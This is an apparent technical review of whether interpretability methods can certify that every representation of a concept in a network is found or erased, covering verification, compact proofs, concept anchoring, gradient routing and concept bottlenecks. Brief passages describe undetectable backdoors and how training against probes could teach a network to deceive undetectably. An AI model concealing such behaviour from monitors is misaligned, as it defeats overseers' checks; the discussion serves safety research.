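A researcher can certify that a stated set of readers gains little from the activations. Xu and colleagues prove that the usable information measured on a sample is close to the true value if the set of readers isn't too complex. For one kind of linear reader and $N$ samples, the error is at most

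$$\frac{M}{2\sqrt{N}}\left(1 + 4\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right)$$

with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$. Here $M = (k_x + k_y)^2 + \ln 2\pi$, where $k_x$ and $k_y$ are the greatest lengths of the activations and labels. The bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. If both greatest lengths are 1, a million samples limit the error to 0.035 with 95% confidence. A perfect prediction of a label that is equally often $+1$ and $-1$ would be worth 0.5.

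But this result covers only readers whose weights have a total length of at most 1. Suppose mentioning the bridge moves the activation by 0.1 along one direction and nothing else affects that direction. A reader with a weight of 20 predicts the label perfectly. A reader with a weight of 1 can only predict $\pm 0.05$, and the usable information is 0.049, barely more than the possible error. Allowing larger weights would let the search detect the concept, but the bound would be looser.

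The theorem concerns the best reader in the set, but when the readers are neural networks, training may not find it. A poor score could then mean either that the information isn't usable or that training stopped at a bad reader.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version, which measures what a reader gains from a representation beyond what it already has from another variable. A search for a second bridge direction could use this version to measure what the rest of the layer adds to the first. It would find a fragment that covers other cases but miss an exact copy, because a copy adds nothing and the result would be zero.

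### Checking every input in a region

Verification is meant to avoid the limits of sampling by proving a claim for every input in a region. The claim is usually that no input in the region produces an output the researcher has defined as unsafe. *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz and colleagues, introduced an exact method for networks built from ReLUs.

If we know which ReLUs have positive inputs, the network is linear and easy to check. But a network with 300 ReLUs has $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, combinations of positive and negative inputs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that Reluplex is designed to delay splitting the problem into these cases, though it may still have to consider exponentially many. On a prototype of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, Reluplex handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods could.

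Katz and colleagues also claimed that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out verifying a particular network.

Another obstacle to searching for a concept is that a verifier needs an exact description of the inputs, and nobody can write a formula for all passages that mention the bridge. Researchers can describe a region of small changes around a chosen example, and Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used these regions in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* to check circuits in image networks. They joined a copy of the circuit to the full network and gave both the same input. A verifier then proved that the two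 outputs differed by no more than a set amount anywhere in the region. They could also certify that the circuit still worked for every value that the removed parts could take in a region. Circuits found by testing samples could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input.

This establishes that the circuit is sufficient, but the circuit can still omit a representation of the concept. A toy example from Hadad and colleagues shows this. A network has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components with the values

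$$x_2,\quad x_1,\quad x_1,\quad x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad 0,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. Combining all six in this way gives $x_2$. The first component alone gives the same output for every input, and no smaller circuit could. But the second and fourth components together also give $x_2$, so a perfect proof about the smallest circuit leaves out another place where the network holds the same information.

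Inspection can fail completely when someone deliberately hides a behaviour in a network. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove for a restricted class of networks that a planted behaviour can leave the weights almost statistically indistinguishable from honestly trained ones. They also prove that, for these networks and under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can feasibly find the inputs that trigger the behaviour.

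### Limiting the effect of what was missed

A researcher who can't list everything in a network may still be able to put an upper bound on how much the unlisted part affects the output. Suppose the network's score for "bridge" is the activation's component along a unit vector $u$. Everything the SAE missed is in its residual, so removing the residual can't change the score by more than the residual's length.

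This bound is too weak to be useful. At 71% explained variance, the residual's root-mean-square length is about 54% of the activation's distance from its average. But the score depends only on the direction $u$, and in a layer with 4,096 dimensions that vary equally, the typical variation along $u$ is $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 1.6%, of that same distance. The bound therefore allows the missed features to change the score by 34 times its normal variation. The SAE would have to explain 99.98% of the variance to reduce the bound to the score's normal variation.

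Even this calculation can understate the residual, because 54% is an average over all tokens. On a kind of passage that accounts for one token in 200,000, the residual could be up to 447 times as long and still be consistent with that average.

The crude bound assumes that the whole residual points along $u$. The researcher could instead remove the residual and check whether the network's answers change. If none change in 3,000 independent passages, she can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of answers would change on passages from the same source. This limit is much more useful and covers everything in the residual, including parts nobody can name, but it again applies only to that source.

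A proof that covers every input requires more knowledge of the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turned explanations of small transformers into guarantees of their accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. The proof assumes that any part of the network the explanation doesn't cover harms performance as much as possible.

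Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the models attend far more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. There are $64^4$, or about 17 million, possible inputs, which is few enough to run the models on all of them for comparison.

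| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.9% | $2^{47}$ |
| Use the model's division into separate paths | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, because Gross and colleagues proved that success on these implies success on the others. The third proof is shorter still, but its worst-case assumptions make the accuracy it guarantees 30 points lower than the true accuracy of 99.9%.

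These worst-case assumptions weaken a guarantee much more as parts of a network combine. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of several matrices separately, every error was small. But the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, so the guarantee was trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't add up in the worst way. If so, a better search for features would not be enough to fix the problem.

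*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how the same thing happens across layers. A crosscoder is a kind of SAE that reconstructs several layers from a single set of latents. If layer $l$ can magnify a difference in its input by up to $K_l$, and predicting that layer from the reconstruction of the layer before adds an error of $\tau_l$, then the total error obeys

$$\varepsilon_l \leq K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l.$$

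Suppose each layer can at most double a difference in its input and adds an error of 0.01. After ten layers, the bound on the total error is $0.01 \times (2^{10} - 1) \approx 10.2$, which is too large to be useful for activations of length 1, even though the real error may stay tiny.

In the study's main test, on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the bound was informative within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Part of the error came from latents that affect the same neuron at once, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on such overlap. This raised the strongest latent's share of the input to a neuron from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. In one layer, a crosscoder with a moderate penalty kept 63% of its performance when only the strongest latent at each neuron remained, compared with 10% for an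 ordinary crosscoder.

This makes a crosscoder easier to prove things about, but not necessarily more complete. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* also describes work by Wu and colleagues, who found that a more detailed explanation of a network gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. However, these guarantees so far cover only toy networks or single layers. They also concern accuracy, so they cannot rule out a copy of a concept that never affects the output.

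### Guarantees against false discoveries

Some statistical guarantees for feature searches limit a different kind of error. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a method called knockoffs to find latents related to whether a film review is positive or negative. For each latent, the method creates a fake one with the same correlations to the other latents but no information about the label beyond what the real latents provide. A classifier then uses both sets, and each real latent gets the score

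$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|,$$

where $\beta_j$ is its weight and $\tilde\beta_j$ is the weight of its fake. A useless latent is as likely to have a negative score as a positive one. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method selects latents with scores of at least $t$, where $t$ is the lowest threshold for which

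$$\frac{1 + \text{number of scores} \leq -t}{\text{number of scores} \geq t} \leq q.$$

With $q = 0.1$, Enkhbayar selected 129 of 512 latents in an SAE for Pythia-70M. The guarantee is that false discoveries make up at most 10% of the selection on average over repeated experiments, which is weaker than Enkhbayar's statement that at most 10% of these 129 are false. The proof also requires knowing the distribution of the latents, which Enkhbayar approximates with a normal distribution, although many latents are often exactly zero.

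The guarantee limits false discoveries but not misses, so a method that selected nothing would satisfy it. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the latents represent noise or spurious correlations, but a latent may carry information even if the method doesn't select it. The test also covered only the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 latents, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that this filter may miss rare but important features.

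The method is especially bad at finding every representation of one concept. With $q = 0.1$, it selects either no latents or at least ten, because the numerator is at least 1. If only two latents represent the bridge, it will either select neither or include at least eight others. It also tests whether each latent adds information that the others don't provide. If two latents are exact copies, neither adds anything to the other, so the method treats both as uninformative.

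## Fixing a concept's place during training

Every search described so far starts from a network in which nobody chose where each concept would be represented. A researcher could instead choose a place for a concept before training, and train the network to represent it there. She would then know, without searching, one place where the network represents the concept. The network might also represent it elsewhere, depending on how training enforces her choice.

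### Sparse Concept Anchoring

Fraser and Wielopolski call their method Sparse Concept Anchoring. They tested it on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The input is a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue between 0 and 1. An encoder turns the colour into an activation $z$ with four or five entries, the network rescales this to length 1, and a decoder rebuilds the colour from the result:

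$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\|z\|}.$$

Every activation therefore lies on a sphere, and only its direction carries information.

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus several weighted penalties. The separation penalty keeps activations from bunching together. For a batch of $B$ colours, it is

$$\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} (\hat z_i \cdot \hat z_j)^{100}.$$

The high power means only very similar pairs add much to the sum. A pair with a cosine similarity of 0.99 adds 0.37, while a pair at 0.9 adds 0.00003.

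The anchor penalty pulls examples labelled "red" towards a chosen unit vector $v$, in this case the first axis:

$$1 - \hat z \cdot v.$$

The penalty is 0 when the activation points along $v$ and 2 when it points the opposite way. For a concept that needs a plane, such as hue, the penalty is instead the sum of the activation's squared entries outside the chosen dimensions, so the network can arrange the concept freely within those dimensions.

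An anchor doesn't stop other colours from using the same dimension. To reserve it for red, Fraser and Wielopolski add two repulsion penalties that apply to every colour and need no labels:

$$\hat z_1^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max(0, -\hat z_1).$$

The squared term pushes activations away from both ends of the first axis, and the other term adds to the push away from the negative end. This repulsion starts strong and fades by about halfway through training, while the anchor pulls red into the cleared space.

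After training, they remove red in one of two ways. While the network runs, *suppression* subtracts the activations' component along $v$, as INLP does with a probe's direction.

*Weight ablation* permanently sets to zero all the weights that write to the red dimension or read from it. This happens before the rescaling, so the network stretches whatever is left back to length 1.

### What happened to red and cyan

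For each experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 autoencoders on 96,064 samples each. About 83 of the samples had the label "red". They deliberately made the labels unreliable, so even pure red was labeled only 8% of the time.

The label count is larger than it sounds, because the samples are repeated draws from a grid of 512 colours. Each colour appears about 188 times, while a language model would rarely see the same passage that often. Pure red alone should receive about 15 of the labels.

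This is how much each intervention raised the reconstruction error, which was 0.00 beforehand:

| | Anchor only: suppression | Anchor only: ablation | Reserved dimension: suppression | Reserved dimension: ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With only an anchor, the network placed cyan at the opposite end of the red axis, so zeroing the dimension destroyed both colours. Reserving the dimension prevented this. Subtracting the whole component would also damage cyan, because it removes negative components as well as positive ones. A more general version in the paper's appendix acts only on positive components, which fits the results in the table.

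These figures come from favourable runs. From each set of 60 runs, Fraser and Wielopolski shortlisted the models with the best trade-offs between reconstruction, layout and selectivity, then chose the most selective one. They measured selectivity as the $R^2$ between a colour's similarity to red and the damage to it. With a reserved dimension, weight ablation had an average $R^2$ of 0.86, with a standard deviation of 0.15, but the chosen model scored 0.98. All 60 runs produced the intended layout, so achieving it doesn't depend on luck, but someone training one large language model couldn't pick the most selective of 60 runs.

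They also describe the side effects of ablation as bounded by the geometry, but the figures they derive only predict the damage to red. If the decoder outputs middle grey in place of red, the error is 1/4, and if it outputs a random colour, the expected error is 1/3. The measured errors of 0.284 and 0.343 are slightly higher, so neither prediction is an upper bound. The predictions also don't limit the damage to other colours.

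### Only red in the dimension, or red only in the dimension

A researcher can delete a concept cleanly only if nothing else uses the reserved dimension and the concept isn't represented anywhere else. The repulsion penalties encourage the first condition, but no penalty directly enforces the second.

In the colour network, the geometry does much to prevent a copy of red from forming away from the anchor. If a red example has a component $c$ along the anchor, the squared length left for everything else is $1 - c^2$, so an activation exactly at the anchor has no room for a copy. Pure red can go there because the network has nothing else to represent about it. But the activation for a token in a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge also has to represent grammar, topic and much more. If its component along the anchor is 0.5, three-quarters of the squared length lies elsewhere, and a second bridge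 direction could have a component of 0.3 without changing the anchor penalty.

The small network also has almost no spare capacity. A colour has three independent quantities, as does a point on a sphere in four dimensions. A point on a sphere in five dimensions has only one more. The decoder receives only this activation, so information about the colour cannot reach it by another route.

A transformer layer has thousands of dimensions, and information can bypass any layer through the residual stream or arrive by attention from another token that mentions the concept. Fraser and Wielopolski list both routes as open questions. Even if neither route carried a copy of the concept, later layers might make up for its loss, as they do after other ablations. The results for red are therefore good evidence that training can put a concept in a chosen place, but weak evidence that a large network would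 keep it only there.

A high reconstruction error also does not prove that the information about red is gone. Suppressing pure red leaves an activation of length close to zero, while the activation for cyan still has length 1, so a new decoder could learn that a very short activation means red. Fraser and Wielopolski acknowledge a similar problem with weight ablation, where unusually small values before the rescaling could reveal which inputs contained the deleted concept. The method therefore does not guarantee erasure, and it guarantees concept coverage only if the anchored copy is the only one.

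Fixing a concept's place during training could still make a search easier. A researcher could reserve more dimensions than the concept seems to need, then search within them after training. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest this for concepts whose shape nobody knows in advance, but they call it speculative.

They acknowledge other obstacles to using the method in language models. Colour labels are unambiguous, but labels for abstract concepts are subjective and depend on context, so a language model may need a larger share of labelled examples. Using many anchors at once could make them interfere with each other and with the main task. They also had to vary the strength of the penalties during training because they found no fixed settings that worked.

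### Does this teach a network to hide concepts?

Some safety researchers object to any training that uses interpretability tools, and call it "the most forbidden technique". If training penalises a network whenever a probe detects deception, the network may learn to deceive in ways the probe can't detect. In *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, Fraser and Wielopolski reply that their method never penalises a network for representing a concept and only encourages it to do so in a particular place: "if the model is going to represent red, it should represent it here".

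This answer is convincing for the anchor penalty, which does not reward concealment, but less so for the repulsion penalties. Early in training, these push every colour, including red, off the reserved dimension, so the network has to represent red elsewhere for a while. If early structure is as hard to change as Fraser and Wielopolski believe, a large network might keep its early version of a concept and add another at the anchor. The five-dimensional network evidently kept no early version of red that its decoder could use, but it had little room for one.

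### Routing what a network learns

Another approach, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in *Gradient Routing* (2024), controls which weights learn from which data. Normally every training example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients, which determine how the weights change, by a mask that depends on the example. If the mask lets passages about the bridge update only one region of the network, a researcher can delete that region afterwards. Fraser and Wielopolski say they missed this work in their literature review. Gradient routing and anchoring can both use imperfect labels, but gradient routing limits which weights each example can update, while anchoring shapes the activations directly.

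*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out a leak in the original method, which masks gradients at the activations. Suppose a layer computes activations $a$ and then an output $W_{\text{down}}\,a$. Blocking the gradient at $a$ protects the weights before it, but the gradient for $W_{\text{down}}$ doesn't pass through $a$, so passages about the bridge can still change $W_{\text{down}}$.

*Beyond Data Filtering* masks the gradients of the weights themselves. It divides the weights into a part to forget, $\theta_f$, and a part to keep, $\theta_k$:

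1. Examples of the unwanted knowledge do not update $\theta_k$.
2. On ordinary examples, the network runs with $\theta_f$ set to zero.
3. After training, the researcher sets $\theta_f$ to zero permanently.

If every example is labelled correctly, the weights in $\theta_k$ change only on ordinary examples, and $\theta_f$ is switched off whenever they do. Apart from details of the optimiser, the final network is the same as one trained on the ordinary examples alone. This guarantees that nothing learned from the unwanted examples can remain in any layer or direction, however many copies there were.

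This is a kind of erasure defined by where knowledge came from, not by what a probe can read. A probe could still detect the words "Golden Gate Bridge" in a prompt. The network can also learn about the bridge from passages that the labels missed. If the labels miss 1% of a million passages that mention the bridge, the weights meant to be kept still learn from those 10,000.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies routing to a model that already holds hazardous knowledge. It uses mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. Hazardous text updates only a set of removable experts, and general text updates only the original ones. The router learns from both kinds of text but cannot send general text to the removable experts. The paper argues that the old knowledge in the original experts loses its support and decays.

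This gives a weaker guarantee than training from scratch with correct labels, because the old copies may not decay completely. The attention layers, the embeddings and the experts that all tokens share stay frozen throughout, so any hazardous knowledge they already contain remains.

Routing can also damage the rest of the network. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), researchers divided the neurons in each MLP layer into two groups and let repeated passages update only one group, hoping to confine memorised text there. The network performed worse than a normal one even before they removed any neurons. As training went on, removing the memorisation neurons also did more harm to performance on new text, which suggests that the other neurons had come to depend on them. A direct way to discourage this dependence is to run ordinary examples with the removable part switched off, as *Beyond Data Filtering*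 does.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model sends every prediction through a list of named concepts. One part of the network turns an input $x$ into concept scores $c$, and another predicts the output from those scores alone:

$$x \rightarrow c \rightarrow y.$$

Training needs labels for the concepts as well as the outputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from the interpretability company Guide Labs, credits the design to Koh and colleagues (2020).

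A strict bottleneck guarantees sufficiency by construction because the last part of the network receives only the scores. Earlier layers may contain ten copies of a concept, but those copies can affect the output only through the scores.

However, a score can carry more than its name suggests, a problem known as concept leakage. Suppose a network has a single concept, "bridge", and sorts photographs into three classes. It learns to give the concept a score $k$ of 0.9 for a bridge by day, 0.7 for a bridge at night and 0 for anything else. The last layer then computes a value for each class and picks the highest:

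| | No bridge: $0$ | Bridge at night: $10k - 5$ | Bridge by day: $30k - 21$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 0.9$ | 0 | **4** | **6** |
| $k = 0.7$ | 0 | **2** | 0 |
| $k = 0$ | **0** | $-5$ | $-21$ |

The network classifies every photograph correctly, although "night" is not on its list of concepts. Training can reward this because lowering the score from 0.9 to 0.7 on a night photograph adds about 0.25 to the usual concept loss, while guessing between day and night gives a loss of 0.69.

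Because of leakage, the scores can be sufficient even when the named concepts are not. Leakage also makes deletion unreliable. If the score for "San Francisco" carries some information about the bridge, setting the "bridge" score to zero does not remove that information.

According to Guide Labs, Koh and colleagues' remedy was to train the last part of the network on the true labels instead of the predicted scores. A bridge then counts as 1 both by day and at night, so the last part can't learn to use the difference. But the model also loses any useful information that the list of concepts leaves out, and no list covers everything a language model needs.

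### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs tries to keep that information in its language model Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. The results below are the company's own. It labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts and placed a concept module between the last layer and the part that scores possible tokens. The module splits the last activation $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

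The vector $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of directions for the labelled concepts, and $\hat u$ is a similar sum for concepts that the model discovers during training. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is whatever remains. Since the score of a token $y$ is the dot product of $h$ with a vector $W_y$, it splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \hat k \cdot W_y + \hat u \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

This split is exact because the residual is defined as $h - \hat k - \hat u$. The three parts would add up to $h$ even if the concept directions were random. The split accounts for the whole activation without listing every feature in it, so it does not guarantee feature coverage.

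The size of the residual's effect is more informative. Guide Labs measures the share of a token's score that comes from the concepts:

$$\frac{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y|}{|\hat k \cdot W_y| + |\hat u \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}.$$

The average for the finished base model was 0.876, counting both labelled concepts and discovered ones, which have no label in advance. This measure can understate the residual when contributions cancel. If the two groups of concepts contribute 5 and $-4$ and the residual contributes 1, the concepts' share is 0.9, although the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

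Removing the residual would make the concepts sufficient by construction, as in a strict bottleneck. When Guide Labs tried this in a smaller model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, was about 31% instead of 36%, and the model was also worse at predicting text. The company kept the residual in Steerling-8B, so that model's concepts are only approximately sufficient.

Unlike anchoring, Steerling-8B's training includes a penalty that discourages second copies of a concept. It penalises linear correlation between $\hat k$ and $\hat u$, and Guide Labs later added the same penalty between $\hat k$ and $\varepsilon$. A copy of the labelled bridge concept in $\hat u$ or $\varepsilon$ would be correlated with the original in $\hat k$, so the penalty pushes training to remove it.

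The penalty reduces such overlap but doesn't rule it out. By Guide Labs' measure, the dependence between labelled and discovered concepts rose sharply late in the first stage of training, then fell from 1.907 to 1.546 in the next stage. The penalty would also miss a signal that reverses between contexts, like the one that survived erasure in the two-context example. It applies only to the last activation, so earlier layers can still represent a concept in many places. Guide Labs says it does not claim that the entire model is understandable.

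### Does a labelled concept control the model?

In a short forum post, *Steerling-8B*, a pseudonymous critic raised a different concern, that training the activations to match labels might make the model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The critic relied on the company's announcement and asked for corrections.

As Guide Labs describes the architecture, labelled concepts do affect the output, because $\hat k$ is part of the vector that determines every token's score. But a weaker form of the concern remains, because the label may describe only some of the information in a concept's activation, as with leakage, and the model may make much of a decision in layers before the module.

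Guide Labs' steering tests show that knowing a concept's direction does not guarantee control over the concept. The company added concept directions to the activations of a model from the end of the first training stage, then had a language model grade the resulting text from 0 to 2. Steering scored higher than prompting on expressing the chosen concept (1.07 versus 0.91) but much lower on text quality (0.97 versus 1.59). Some less common concepts, roughly a third by Guide Labs' estimate, never became active in the module, however strongly the researchers steered. The module detects a concept with one set of weights and writes it with another, so adding the written direction earlier in the network may not trigger the detector. Further training that included steering raised the scores to 1.25 for concept expression and 1.06 for text quality.

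Suppressing a concept caused a problem much like the one with cyan. Subtracting the direction for publishing made words such as "ISBN" less likely, but it also made unrelated words that pointed the opposite way, such as "breakpoints", more likely. Guide Labs now subtracts a concept's effect only from words the concept would have made more likely.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that four measures of interpretability improve as the company's models receive more computing power. The detection of labelled concepts and their separation from discovered ones depend mostly on model size. How well a concept's direction matches its label depends more on the amount of training data. On the fourth measure, the share of the score that comes from concepts, Steerling-8B fell short of the 0.919 predicted from the smaller models.

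Only the separation measure is relevant to extra copies, and it has the same gaps as the penalty. An outside researcher could test for copies more directly by erasing a labelled concept from the last activation, then searching for it again in that activation and in each earlier layer. However, a probe could still succeed by reading a correlated concept.
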